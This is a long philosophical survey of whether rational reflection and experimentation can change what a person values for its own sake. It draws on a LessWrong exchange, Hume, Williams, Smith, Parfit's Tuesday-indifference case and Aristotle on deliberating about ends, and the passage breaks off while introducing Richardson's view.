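# Whether rational reflection and experimentation can reliably revise a person's ultimate values

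## What an ultimate value is, and what would count as revising one

A person's ultimate values are what the person wants or cares about for its own sake, such as the welfare of a child, freedom from pain, or knowledge with no practical use. Philosophers also call these intrinsic desires or final ends, psychologists call them terminal values, and decision theorists call them fundamental preferences. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because it leads to something else they want, as money is for most people. Ultimate values change over a lifetime. People lose a faith, come to care about animals, stop caring about a football club, or put friendship above an ambition that once came first. Moral philosophers have long asked whether people can bring about such changes by careful thought and by trying things out, and whether the results should be trusted. In the eighteenth century,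 David Hume argued that reasoning can correct beliefs and find means but cannot show a final desire to be wrong, and much of the later debate starts from his view.

The question came up on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, in the comments on *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)*, a post about a book by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. The book presents human beings as hosts for two kinds of replicator, genes and memes (units of culture that people copy from one another), and urges readers to use reason to pursue goals of their own. The reviewer added that these goals are complex and often arbitrary, but that people can work them out further by consulting their desires about their own desires and by making their preferences consistent. Two commenters disagreed about what such goals could be. One of them wrote that it was still an open question how people's "ultimate"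 values "relate to the outcome of rational reflection and experimentation by the individual".

### The exchange

The other commenter had been defending a model from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a signal that scores their performance. The model divides a person into an agent that learns and acts, an environment, and a reward signal that defines success. Whatever the signal rewards is an ultimate value, and everything the person learns, including tastes, is a guide to getting more of it. Ordinary learning cannot change ultimate values in this model, because they are the standard by which learning is scored. The commenter concluded from this that ultimate values do sometimes change, but through malfunctions, as when a meme captures someone's loyalties, and that evolution tends to produce organisms that resist such changes. The commenter still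 gave reflection and experimentation a modest role, since they might help people recover from such a capture.

The critic of the model held that people learn values as well as facts from experience. On this view, a person's concepts come from their own history, so what they learn to seek need not match anything natural selection favoured, and people who find an activity rewarding tell others about it. Experience thus gives each person a standpoint that does not come simply from genes or culture, and the critic expected this standpoint to survive rational reflection. The critic also suspected that the formal models the defender cited fit living organisms badly, because they assign exact numbers to utilities. The defender was more bothered by the human body's many pain sensors, each a separate reward channel, and by how much people know innately about which actions hurt, but did not think either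 fact invalidated the model.

Near the end, the critic suggested that one might view the whole concept of rationality as a memeplex, a group of memes that spread better together than apart, and added that rational reflection leading to "its rejection" was possible but seemed unlikely. "Its" refers to rationality, so the remark does not imply that reflection will leave people's ultimate values unchanged. A monk who reasons his way out of his vocation has rejected an ultimate value without rejecting rationality. The defender replied that rationality and values are nearly independent, since a person can pursue practically any values rationally, though a dose of rationality might affect crazy ones. The critic mostly agreed, but thought the independence less than total and left the subject for another day. Both allowed that reflection might change values, but neither tried to say how much.

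### Wanting something for its own sake

Part of the disagreement is about the word "ultimate". Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, calls a desire basic if no other desire, together with the person's beliefs, motivates it. Wanting a drink of water is normally basic. Wanting to turn on the tap is not, because the person wants that only to get the drink. But suppose that years of getting water from taps have conditioned someone to want to turn them on for its own sake. She would want to turn on the tap even if she knew that the water company had cut off the supply. Her desire grew out of a means, and the same causes gave everyone else only a habit. Hubin still counts it as basic because what matters is how the desire now relates to her other desires and beliefs.

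The defender on LessWrong instead defined an ultimate value as whatever the reward signal responds to. The two definitions give different results in the cases that matter here. A reward signal that never changed could still give a person new desires that are basic in Hubin's sense, without any defect in the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a more ordinary case than the taps, from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A small child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. Reward learning will then tend to give the child an intrinsic desire for her presence, whether or not the child ever notices that she is useful.

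Schroeder's theory of desire is otherwise close to the reward-signal model. It holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, but the set of things that drive this learning grows with experience. The defender's claim that the set stays fixed is an additional assumption, supported by little more than the general point that evolution favours robust designs. The critic seems to have been right that people acquire ultimate values from experience. This gives little support to the idea that reflection can revise those values, however, because the child acquires them without reflecting.

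A desire's content, like its history, does not settle whether it is ultimate. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli 2023), a survey of how decision theory handles people whose preferences shift, describes two believers. One wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it. The other wants to do good because she wants to obey God and thinks God commands doing good. Both want the same two things, but the first's ultimate desire is to do good and the second's is to obey God. If both lost their faith, the first would presumably keep trying to do good, while the second might see no point in it.

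Many desires are both intrinsic and instrumental. A citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule for its own sake and also because she thinks it reduces corruption. If she is persuaded that she is wrong about corruption, she loses one reason for her preference but keeps the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts a desire as intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for itself. It also describes realizer desires, which are neither basic nor quite instrumental. Someone who wants to be civil may want not to yell at the drunk under his window, since keeping quiet is a way of being civil rather than a means to it. Realizer desires make first-person reports of value change harder to interpret, because a person who announces a new ultimate value after hard thinking may have found a new instance of an old one, and it is not easy to tell the two apart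 by introspection.

Strohmaier and Messerli define a change in fundamental preferences broadly, as gaining, losing or altering at least one preference that rests on no further preference. Since a preference compares two options, reordering what one cares about also counts. If a person learns that the left-hand of two lottery tickets has won, she comes to want that ticket, but her fundamental preferences have not changed, because she wants it only as a way to win, which she wanted from the start.

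Their harder example is an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after a letter tells her that someone she loved has died. She, too, has learned a fact, but it changes her as an injury might, rather than by showing her that parties serve some older purpose badly. So when a change of heart follows new information, we cannot infer that only beliefs about means have changed. The example is also a problem for anyone who wants to credit reflection with a change of values, since it shows that a thought can alter what a person wants without being a reason to want anything different.

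### The redescription objection

The two commenters tested their disagreement on ice cream. The defender argued that people have built-in desires for fat and sugar and learn to associate ice cream and chocolate gateau with them, so a liking for ice cream, if it is a learned value at all, is an instrumental one. The critic argued that hardly anyone would accept lard and sugar in place of their ice cream, so people cannot value it merely as a source of the two. The defender answered that the list of ultimate tastes was never meant to stop at fat and sugar. It might include texture, contrast and diversity, but the defender saw little case for adding "the taste of ice cream". The critic thought one could as easily say that people desire calories, or vitamin C, or simply survival and reproduction, and doubted that any of these descriptions was the true one, at least until the individual endorsed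 it.

We can redescribe almost any apparent change in a person's ultimate values as a change in their beliefs about how to serve a deeper value that stayed the same. If this redescription is always correct, ultimate values never change, so reflection never revises them.

Economists have made the most determined use of it. In a 1977 article that Strohmaier and Messerli examine, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed to explain behaviour without supposing that fundamental tastes change, or even that they differ between people. On their account, a heroin addict wants euphoria throughout and uses heroin to produce it. Consuming euphoria now makes it costlier to produce later, but the addict's demand for it barely falls as the cost rises, so heroin use goes up while the underlying taste stays the same. By the same reasoning, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and later gave them up wanted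 social distinction all along, and shoulder pads stopped supplying it.

The mistaken belief can also be about oneself. A man who takes up gardening at sixty and finds that he loves it may say that he had always been a gardener and never knew. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, models such learning by assuming that people know all the objective features of the available goods but still have to find out which ones they like. The evidence it reviews makes this assumption reasonable. People seem fairly good at predicting their enjoyment of familiar and immediate experiences, but they fail to foresee changes in their own tastes and make systematic errors in forecasting their happiness. These findings establish that people often do not know what they will like, but not that the liking existed beforehand, since a forecast can fail just as badly when the experience creates the taste.

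An explanation that traces a desire to some further end may be true, or it may only redescribe the desire. The obvious test is to remove the supposed further end and see whether the desire survives. If people want ice cream for its fat and sugar, they should lose interest in a tub once they learn it contains neither, however good it tastes. The critic's lard test is to supply the further end from a different source and see whether people are indifferent between the two sources. One could test the economists' explanations in the same ways. Someone who dresses for distinction should stop bothering during a long stay alone in the mountains, and an addict who wants only euphoria should accept any other source that yields as much of it for less.

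These tests have limits. A desire can outlast its purpose for a while out of habit, so the tests must allow for a delay. A desire can also disappear for reasons unconnected with its purpose, as when someone is too upset by the news to want anything. And, as the ice cream exchange shows, someone determined to redescribe a desire can always respond to a failed test by adding more hidden ends, such as texture and contrast when fat and sugar fail. Tests can refute each particular redescription but not the general policy of redescribing. Once the list is long enough to predict exactly which foods a person will accept in place of ice cream, the remaining dispute seems to be only about wording.

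Strohmaier and Messerli therefore judge the policy of holding tastes fixed by its drawbacks. Stigler and Becker's strongest argument for the policy was simplicity, but an explanation that keeps tastes fixed has to posit extra goods and beliefs for every case that doesn't seem to fit. Strohmaier and Messerli, following Bradley, reply that these additions may be just as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace. Such explanations also require ordinary people to have opinions about a great many finely distinguished options, which is psychologically implausible. And if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin, which alters the brain, left every fundamental preference unchanged. The same applies to brain damage, growing up, and pregnancy.

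Decision theorists now have formal models that don't assume a fixed base of fundamental preferences. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) compares a model in which only a person's information changes with one in which her prior beliefs can also change and one in which her fundamental desires can change. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List represent each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. Her preferences can shift when different dimensions begin to motivate her, even if she learns nothing new. A woman who has known for years how dairy cows live, and who one day starts to care, would fit this description. Anyone who claims that she always cared about cows and had only failed to connect them with the dairy she ate needs some evidence that she cared earlier.

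The objection is therefore useful for challenging particular cases but weak as a general doctrine. Anyone who claims that reflection changed an ultimate value should say which deeper value might have stayed constant instead, and what in the person's behaviour counts against that explanation.

### Four meanings of "reliably"

Suppose that some changes of ultimate value are real. The claim that reflection produces them reliably can still mean very different things.

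The claim that reflection can reliably revise ultimate values might mean only that people who think hard about their values change them more often than people who do not. This reading is the easiest to test and the least interesting. Hubin imagines that vivid awareness of the facts triggers an electrochemical state in the brain that causes bizarre, unrelated desires or destroys the capacity to desire. Reflection would then be a powerful cause of value change, but a sensible person would avoid it.

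A better reading asks whether the change follows relevant considerations. Hubin distinguishes whether a desire *would* survive reflection from whether it *should*. You might no longer want to spend your life with someone if you knew every thought that person had ever had, and a diner who vividly pictured where tripe comes from might no longer want it for dinner. Hubin attributes such losses to insecurity or squeamishness. He sees nothing in them that counts against acting on the desire while one has it, so the loss of a desire under reflection does not by itself show that the desire was faulty.

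It is harder to say what makes a consideration relevant to an ultimate value than to an instrumental one. News about the water supply, for example, is clearly relevant to wanting the tap on. Hubin thinks that one can examine the causes, content and consequences of basic desires, but not the reasons for them, because there are none. He still allows a limited kind of relevance, since one desire can affect the satisfaction of others. He cites John Stuart Mill's paradox of happiness, in which people whose overriding desire is their own happiness do better if they come to care about other things. Such people have instrumental grounds for acquiring new ultimate values.

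Reliability can also mean repeatability, which is whether a person would end up in the same place if she reflected again next month, met the arguments in a different order, or started out in a worse mood. A 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some reason to doubt that she would. They gave people two bets with almost the same expected value, around four dollars, but with different maximum gains and losses. People favoured one bet when asked to choose, but the same people were often willing to pay more for the other when asked to bid for each. If the difference between choosing and bidding is enough to reverse a preference, there may be no stable preference for reflection to discover. Small gambles are far from anyone's deepest commitments, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than that it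 is severe for ultimate values. Repeatability is also not enough on its own, because a thoroughly indoctrinated person may reach the same conclusion every time.

The most ambitious reading is that reflection arrives at values that are correct by a standard independent of the person. Hubin points out that for any set of desires, one can construct an external standard that condemns it and, if the set is consistent, another that approves it. A desire may fall short of a moral, aesthetic or prudential standard, but to show that the desire is irrational, one would have to show that rationality requires everyone to accept that standard. Hubin finds that his opponents have not shown this.

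Only the reading in terms of correctness assumes outright that an ultimate value can be mistaken. Followers of Hume hold that desires do not represent the world and so cannot be true or false. They can investigate whether reflection has effects, and whether those effects repeat, without giving up that view. Whether responsiveness to relevant considerations requires that values can be mistaken is contested, and depends on what the relevant considerations are. If they show that a thing is worth wanting, then values can be mistaken. If they concern only how a value fits with the person's other values, or whether it depends on a false belief, then a value can be ill-suited to the person who holds it but not mistaken.

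People adopt the stronger presupposition without noticing. For example, the defender of the reward-signal model spoke of malfunctions and victims who might recover with the help of reflection. Calling this recovery means treating the values a person had before the capture as the right ones, but the only support for that in the model is that those values came first.

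## Whether reasoning can change what a person wants for its own sake

Philosophers who doubt that reasoning can change ultimate values usually start from a remark in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 2, part 3, section 3): "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". By passions Hume meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. The remark suggests an argument with two premises:

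1. Reasoning produces a new desire only from a desire the person already has.
2. An ultimate desire is not derived from any other desire.
3. So reasoning neither creates nor removes ultimate desires.

Premise 1 is plausible in everyday cases. A guest who learns that the last train goes at ten will want to leave the party by half past nine, but only because she wants to get home. The same fact would not make a guest who is staying the night want to leave. Reasoning can also remove the first guest's desire to leave early by showing her that trains run until morning, since she then no longer needs to leave early to get home. An ultimate desire does not depend on serving another desire, so reasoning cannot remove it in this way.

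Hume's own argument for the conclusion, as Hubin reconstructs it, is that desires are "original existences" that represent nothing, so they cannot be true or false and cannot conflict with reason. A desire can be unreasonable only because of a belief behind it, either that something exists or that satisfying the desire will have certain effects. Someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires has an unreasonable desire in this sense. But if a man has his facts right and still prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, his preference is not unreasonable on this view.

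Hubin accepts something close to Hume's conclusion but rejects this argument for it. He imagines a gambler who wants only to win as much as possible and knows that each spin is independent of the last, but still bets as though it were not. Nothing is wrong with the gambler's beliefs, and his action represents nothing, yet he acts irrationally. So things that are neither true nor false can conflict with reason, and Hume needed another argument to show that ultimate desires cannot.

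### Sinhababu's defence of the first premise

Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a modern version of premise 1, on which reasoning can create, remove, strengthen or weaken a desire only if a desire is among the premises of the reasoning. Some self-described Humeans claim only that every action requires a desire and a belief about means. Sinhababu finds this too weak, because it would let beliefs generate new desires on their own, which would make reason much more than what Hume called the "slave of the passions". He treats his principle as a contingent truth about desire, so evidence about how people think can count against it.

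Sinhababu's opponents offer cases in which someone seems to reason her way to a new desire without starting from an old one. Suppose a student watches a film about dangerous conditions in textile mills, is appalled, and joins a boycott, although she could not have named an earlier desire that explains her decision. Sinhababu answers a counterexample from Stephen Darwall by explaining the agent's emotions, and his theory of desire suggests what he would say about the student. On this theory, vividly imagining that a desire is frustrated causes displeasure, and vivid images intensify the desire. Her distress is what we would expect if she had always wanted people not to suffer and the film intensified that desire.

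This is plausible for the student, since few people are wholly indifferent to suffering they can see. But it is a case of the redescription objection, so it also needs independent evidence. Sinhababu's theory provides some tests, because on his account desires also direct attention to things connected with their objects and cause pleasure when satisfaction becomes more likely. If the student used to notice reports of factory accidents, or was glad to hear of a new safety law, she probably had the desire already. If she showed no such signs, the only evidence for the old desire is that the film moved her. A Humean can then reply that the film changed her by some route other than reasoning. Films often do change people that way, but if Humeans can use either reply, it is hard to think of a case that would count against premise 1.

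Sinhababu responds differently to examples from John Searle, T. M. Scanlon and G. F. Schueler, including one in which a person acts against her own better judgement. He argues that desires and beliefs explain the structure of deliberation in these examples more simply than his opponents' theories do. He also argues, against Christine Korsgaard, that people cannot choose the aims for which they act. If he is right, nobody can finish a period of reflection by simply picking a new ultimate value.

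People can still plan to acquire a desire for something for its own sake. Someone persuaded by Mill's paradox of happiness might take up chess in the hope of coming to love it for its own sake. A Humean will say that reasoning only led her to start playing, and that playing produced the new desire. This seems right, but then the Humean argument, even if sound, allows a good deal of deliberate change by indirect means.

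### Williams on deliberation and imagination

Bernard Williams agreed with Hume that reasons for action depend on what a person already cares about, but he thought philosophers had made deliberation look too simple. In *Internal and external reasons*, an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to that person's "subjective motivational set". Besides desires, the set includes loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction, and dispositions to value things in certain ways. False beliefs do not add reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

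For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding means to ends. A person may work out how to fit several aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or specify an end, such as by settling what would count as an entertaining evening. By imagining something more concretely, she may also lose a desire for it or gain one. Suppose a man who wants fame for its own sake imagines an ordinary week of it, with strangers watching him eat, and finds that he no longer wants it. On Williams's account, deliberation has removed a desire from his motivational set.

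Williams illustrates a limit of deliberation with a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that the family's claim, in the sense at issue, is true only if rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist whatever he had wanted before, and that Owen has no motivation from which that deliberation could start. The family might persuade him with moving speeches, but that would not show that he had reasoned correctly.

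So Williams weakens premise 1 but does not reject it. A new motivation must still start from something already in the person, but it need not be a means to that thing, and this is enough to block the Humean conclusion. Suppose that the man who gave up on fame did so partly because he hates being watched, and that he comes to want a quiet life for its own sake. His hatred of being watched helped produce this desire, but he does not want the quiet life merely to avoid attention, since he would want it even if everyone ignored him. The Humean argument works only if "derived" means the same thing in both premises, but his new desire is derived from an old one in the sense that premise 1 requires while still being underived in the sense that premise 2 requires.

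A strict Humean can answer that picturing things is not reasoning. Williams did not separate the two sharply. He thought there were "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and considered it a merit of his theory that it preserved this unclarity. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, a paper on this part of his view, traces the unclarity partly to the fact that imagination, rather than rules, guides deliberation. This should worry anyone who hopes to revise their values reliably, because the man who pictured strangers at the next table might as easily have pictured the applause, and no rule settled which he should picture. Williams shows how thinking can change ultimate values, but he gives little reason to expect two equally careful thinkers, or one thinker on two evenings, to change them in the same way.

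### Smith's convergence argument

Some philosophers hold that a person's reasons depend on what she would want under better conditions, but they disagree about which conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals, including full information, faultless deliberation from existing motivations (Williams's choice), and ideal virtue. One of the most ambitious proposals, in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), tries to explain how moral judgements could be beliefs about objective facts and also move people to act, if Hume was right that beliefs and desires are separate states and that motivation requires both. Smith argues that believing something is desirable means believing that one would want it if one were fully rational. On this view, a rational person who forms this belief will acquire the desire because she thinks rationality requires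 it.

Smith thinks people form such beliefs by looking for unity among their desires. In a passage that Sinhababu quotes, Smith says that the most important way we "create new and destroy old underived desires" in deliberation is by asking whether our desires are systematically justifiable. Suppose a woman cares for its own sake about the suffering of dogs and horses but not of pigs. She looks for a principle behind her concerns and finds that a concern for every animal that can suffer makes better sense of them than a list of species. She concludes that she would care about pigs if she were fully rational, and she begins to care about them. She has reasoned only from beliefs about desires, not from any desire. If this can happen, premise 1 is false.

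It is less clear that reasoning changes the ultimate desires of people who do not already want their desires to make sense. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, objects that rational deliberation need not include making one's desires systematically justifiable. On this view, someone who loves dogs, ignores pigs and is content with that may be deliberating perfectly well. If the search for unity moves only people who care about unity, they are reasoning from that existing desire, and premise 1 survives. The search for unity also does not determine which desires should change, since the woman could have unified hers by ceasing to care about the dogs.

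Two people can each have a perfectly unified set of desires and still want different things, so Smith added that all fully rational people would converge on the same ultimate desires. This convergence had to include every possible rational being, because agreement among actual people could be an accident. Even if everyone alive happened to want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, people in some other possible world might agree just as completely on something else. Smith expected real people to move towards convergence as critical thinking improved and religious influence declined.

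Thirty years later, Smith (2024) says in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each weigh the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who believes in duties that do not reduce to maximizing welfare. Each has reached reflective equilibrium, with all his beliefs and desires fitting together. If only one of them is an ideal reasoner, he must have started from better premises. But we could say whose premises are better only if we already knew what is desirable, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish. In 1994 Smith had blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not identify either without assuming what is desirable.

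Smith still thinks that a lack of generality, coherence or unity can count against an ultimate desire, but he no longer claims that removing these faults would lead everyone to the same ultimate desires.

### The argument from agency

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent, a being that acts on desires and on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Some kinds of thing have their own standard for what counts as a good one. A good parasite, for example, gets plenty of nourishment from its host. Smith thinks "agent" is such a kind. The best agents do what they have reason to do, and do it robustly, meaning they would still do it if their circumstances were different. He then compares theories of reasons by how economical they are and how robustly their ideal agents succeed.

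A Humean's ideal agent has coherent desires, full knowledge of means, and self-control. Smith thinks this agent could easily fail to get what he wants, because the agent's desires next year may conflict with his plans today, and other people may stand in his way. A Humean can stipulate that the desires happen to harmonise, but cannot criticise anyone whose desires do not. Smith proposes instead that an ideal agent must have two ultimate desires. One is for everyone to have the capacities to learn about means and to satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that use itself requires interfering with others. Agents who all have these desires are better protected from their own later changes of mind and from each other. Anyone who lacks either desire is therefore open to rational criticism, whatever else she wants.

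If this argument works, rational agents converge on the two desires, which is much less than Smith once hoped. Ideal agents may otherwise differ in what they want, both from one another and from their earlier selves. He now thinks he was wrong to find this troubling, because it leaves people free to decide how to live. He also grants that the argument leaves the content and weight of the two desires very vague, and he puts off showing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

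It seems doubtful that a standard for being a good agent gives anyone a reason to meet it. A tapeworm that feeds badly is a poor parasite, but nobody thinks it irrational. A person who is told that she falls short as an agent can ask why she should care. Smith could reply that she cannot stop being an agent, since even asking the question is an action. But she cannot stop being a host to bacteria either, and this gives her no reason to be a good host.

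The appeal to robustness has a gap too. A person's restraint protects other people's projects, but she depends on their restraint to protect hers. In a world where everyone is ideal, anyone who shows restraint also benefits from the restraint of others. Among actual people, a ruthless person may get what she wants more dependably than a considerate one. Smith points out that a dominant agent could lose her power, but a considerate agent's neighbours could also fail to show restraint. His argument is more persuasive as a reason to want a world of ideal agents than as a reason for one person to become ideal in this world.

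Even if the argument is sound, it does not explain how someone who lacked the two desires would come to have them. Smith relies on self-control here, and to show that it needs nothing mysterious, he describes an agent who pinches himself whenever he is not most inclined to do what he believes he has most reason to do, so that the pain brings his inclinations into line. Smith allows that the pinch may come from an ultimate desire to be rational or may be a reflex. In the first case the agent started from a desire he already had, which fits premise 1, and in the second the pinch is not reasoning. Either way, he ends up acting as a person with the missing desires would act, which is not the same as wanting those things for their own sake. Smith could return to his earlier view that beliefs about what is desirable bring desires with them, but then he would have to answer the earlier doubt about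 people who do not care whether their desires are rational.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit rejected the idea that desires supply reasons at all. In *Rationality and Reasons*, he distinguishes object-given reasons, which come from the object of a desire, from state-given reasons, which come from the good effects of having the desire. Suppose you know you will be tortured tomorrow. If you wanted to be tortured, you could look forward to it, so you have a state-given reason to give yourself that desire if you can. But nothing about torture makes it worth wanting, and its painfulness gives you an object-given reason not to want it. Parfit concludes that the desire would be irrational even though it would be rational to cause yourself to have it.

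If all reasons came from desires, nothing about a thing could give us a reason to want it for its own sake. The reason would have to come from our wanting the thing, and wanting a thing is no reason to want it. Everything we have reason to do would then depend on desires that we have no reason to have, which is why Parfit says that desire-based theories are "built on sand". He thinks that Hume himself failed to keep to such a theory. Hume observed that a man who exercises will say that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but that he can give no reason for hating pain. Hume then remarked that something must be "desirable on its own account", though Parfit says that on Hume's own theory he should have written "desired".

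A Humean can accept this, as Hubin does, and deny that ultimate desires ever have reasons behind them. So Parfit needed a case in which an ultimate desire is plainly irrational. In 1984 he described a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs. He knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much and will be just as much his, and that Tuesdays are only a convention of the calendar. Still, he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit says this preference is irrational because the greater pain is a strong reason against it and the day is no reason for it.

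He does not think every desire is open to this criticism. If some people like a sensation that others hate, he thinks nobody is mistaken. He also judges other preferences about time less harshly. In his view, preferring an hour of agony tomorrow to an hour of mild pain now is irrational too, but less so, because a pain's nearness might be some reason to care more about it. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that it is surprisingly hard to justify the common view that only some ways of caring about time are rational.

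Hubin replies that a preference is arbitrary only relative to some standpoint. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be morally arbitrary, but it is not arbitrary from the standpoint of my own interests. Parfit has not shown that reason requires everyone to take up a standpoint from which it makes no difference whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. Hubin also suspects that when people fail to sympathise with a desire, they mistake this for seeing that it is irrational. Someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake baffles us, but on Hubin's view she still has a reason to get one.

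*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by Sharon Street, defends the Tuesday man. Street holds that a fully coherent eccentric makes no mistake, and she asks readers to imagine the man in detail before condemning him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, reports two versions of the man that she considers. In the first, as in Parfit's original story, his attitude reverses at midnight, so he schedules the agonising operation on Monday and tries to cancel it on Tuesday. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and much of what seems wrong may be what he does to that person. In the second version, whom Street calls Indy, the indifference lasts through Tuesday itself, and he may meet the pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might meet the pain of walking on hot coals. Since Indy hardly suffers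 on Tuesdays, his preference no longer looks mad.

Chappell objects that Indy's preference depends on how his pains feel, not on when they occur. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. To test whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, Chappell has him choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would produce the Tuesday suffering and make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

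Chappell's version isolates the preference that Parfit needed, so Street can no longer make the man look sensible by making his Tuesdays bearable. She can still accept that he would choose the intense suffering but deny that he makes a mistake. Chappell's only reply is the intuition that the man is irrational, which Hubin would attribute to a lack of sympathy. But the man could make his concerns more uniform either by starting to mind pain on Tuesdays or by ceasing to mind it on other days. Nearly everyone is sure that only the first would be an improvement, and coherence cannot explain why, which is awkward for Street. The Humean has to say that we are merely consulting our own dislike of pain. That may be so, but many people will be more confident that agony is bad on any day of the week than they are of any theory about where reasons come from.

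### Causing a change and justifying it

Even if Parfit is right that some ultimate desires are mistaken, thinking may not correct them. He describes a smoker who does not care about her distant future and still would not care after deliberating on all the facts. Parfit believes that she has reasons to care, but his theory does not explain what would get her to care.

A thought can also change an ultimate desire without justifying the change, as when news of a death made the outgoing person lose her taste for company. Premise 1 of the Humean argument is a claim about what can cause a desire, so psychological evidence bears on it. Hume's claim that desires cannot be true or false concerns what could justify one, and no experiment on deliberation could refute it. Because people do sometimes argue themselves into new ultimate values, someone can reject premise 1 and still consistently agree with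 Street that the new values are no more correct than the old ones.

For Williams, the man who stopped wanting fame can give a limited justification for the change. He can say that he lost the desire when he saw clearly what fame is, given everything else he cares about, and Williams thinks he has nothing further to get right. A follower of Parfit would also ask whether fame is worth wanting, and would need a way to answer that doesn't rely only on the desires being examined.

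## Deliberating about ends by specifying and reconciling them

According to the Humean argument, reasoning about what to do is a search for means. Several philosophers reply that people also reason about their ends, by working out what those ends amount to and by fitting them together. Each of these philosophers has to explain whether someone who settles what an end amounts to has revised an ultimate value or only filled in the content of a value she already had.

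### Aristotle's denial

The debate usually starts from Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means," which seems to rule out reasoning about ends. A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

In *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, Cammack (2013) reports that most recent scholars think Aristotle did not literally mean that we never deliberate about ends. She disagrees with them. One common defence is that he meant only that nobody deliberates about an end while working out how to achieve it. For example, a doctor takes healing for granted when treating a patient, but she once had to decide whether to become a doctor. Cammack lists Aurel Kolnai among those who read the passage this way. She also cites his 1961–62 paper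 "Deliberation is of Ends" for the much stronger view that we choose only ends.

The stronger view has some merit. Suppose that two drugs would cure a patient, but the cheap one causes weeks of nausea and the other would use up his savings. A doctor who cared only about the cure could toss a coin. The choice is hard because comfort and savings matter too, so she is deliberating about how much each of them matters. But deciding between ends one already has need not change them, and she may still care about comfort, money and health exactly as she did before.

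In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) argues that deliberation includes more than choosing instruments. The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and Wiggins points out that it covers two relations. Some things are instruments for an end, as a cloak is for keeping warm. Others are constituents of the end, so that having them counts as achieving it in whole or in part, as having good friends might be part of living well. If people deliberate about constituents, then someone who asks whether her life should include politics is working out what living well is. Wiggins takes this to be partly an intellectual problem, which people can get wrong. On his reading, a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his character because they show that he has misconceived the end.

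This kind of deliberation can change a person's ultimate values even if everybody wants to live well and deliberation never alters that desire. The idea of living well is so vague that wanting it commits a person to almost nothing. Suppose a man thinks a good life consists in being honoured and, after much reflection, comes to think it consists in friendship. He now grieves over a quarrel he would once have shrugged off, and he would go on caring about his friends even if he lost interest in theories of the good life. By any ordinary standard, he has a new ultimate value.

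Cammack objects to this reading of Aristotle. If specifying an end counts as deliberating about what leads to it, then the distinction between ends and what leads to them collapses, and Aristotle repeats that distinction several times. When he inquires into happiness, he uses verbs that mean "search for", "examine" and "define", not his verb for deliberating. He thought people deliberate only about what is in their power to do, which excludes solstices, the weather and finding buried treasure. On Cammack's interpretation it also excludes ends, because nature sets them, not individuals. People could still reason about ends without deliberating about them, so reflection could correct a person's idea of happiness, but only if human nature supplies a correct answer, and that is the most ambitious of the four readings of "reliably".

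Wiggins's reading also leaves a practical problem, since friendship, politics and study compete for the same hours. If nothing ranks above them, it is hard to see what settles a conflict except perception of the particular situation. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, sees avoiding such "radical incommensurability" as an advantage of his rival interpretation. Henry Richardson responds by denying that rational choice needs a common measure.

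### Richardson's method

In a review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Garver explains that the book tries to remove three obstacles to deliberating about ends. The first is the belief that we deliberate from ends and so cannot deliberate about them. The second is the belief that choosing rationally between conflicting ends requires converting them all into amounts of a single good. The third is the belief that justification has to stop somewhere, so reasoning cannot reach an ultimate end.

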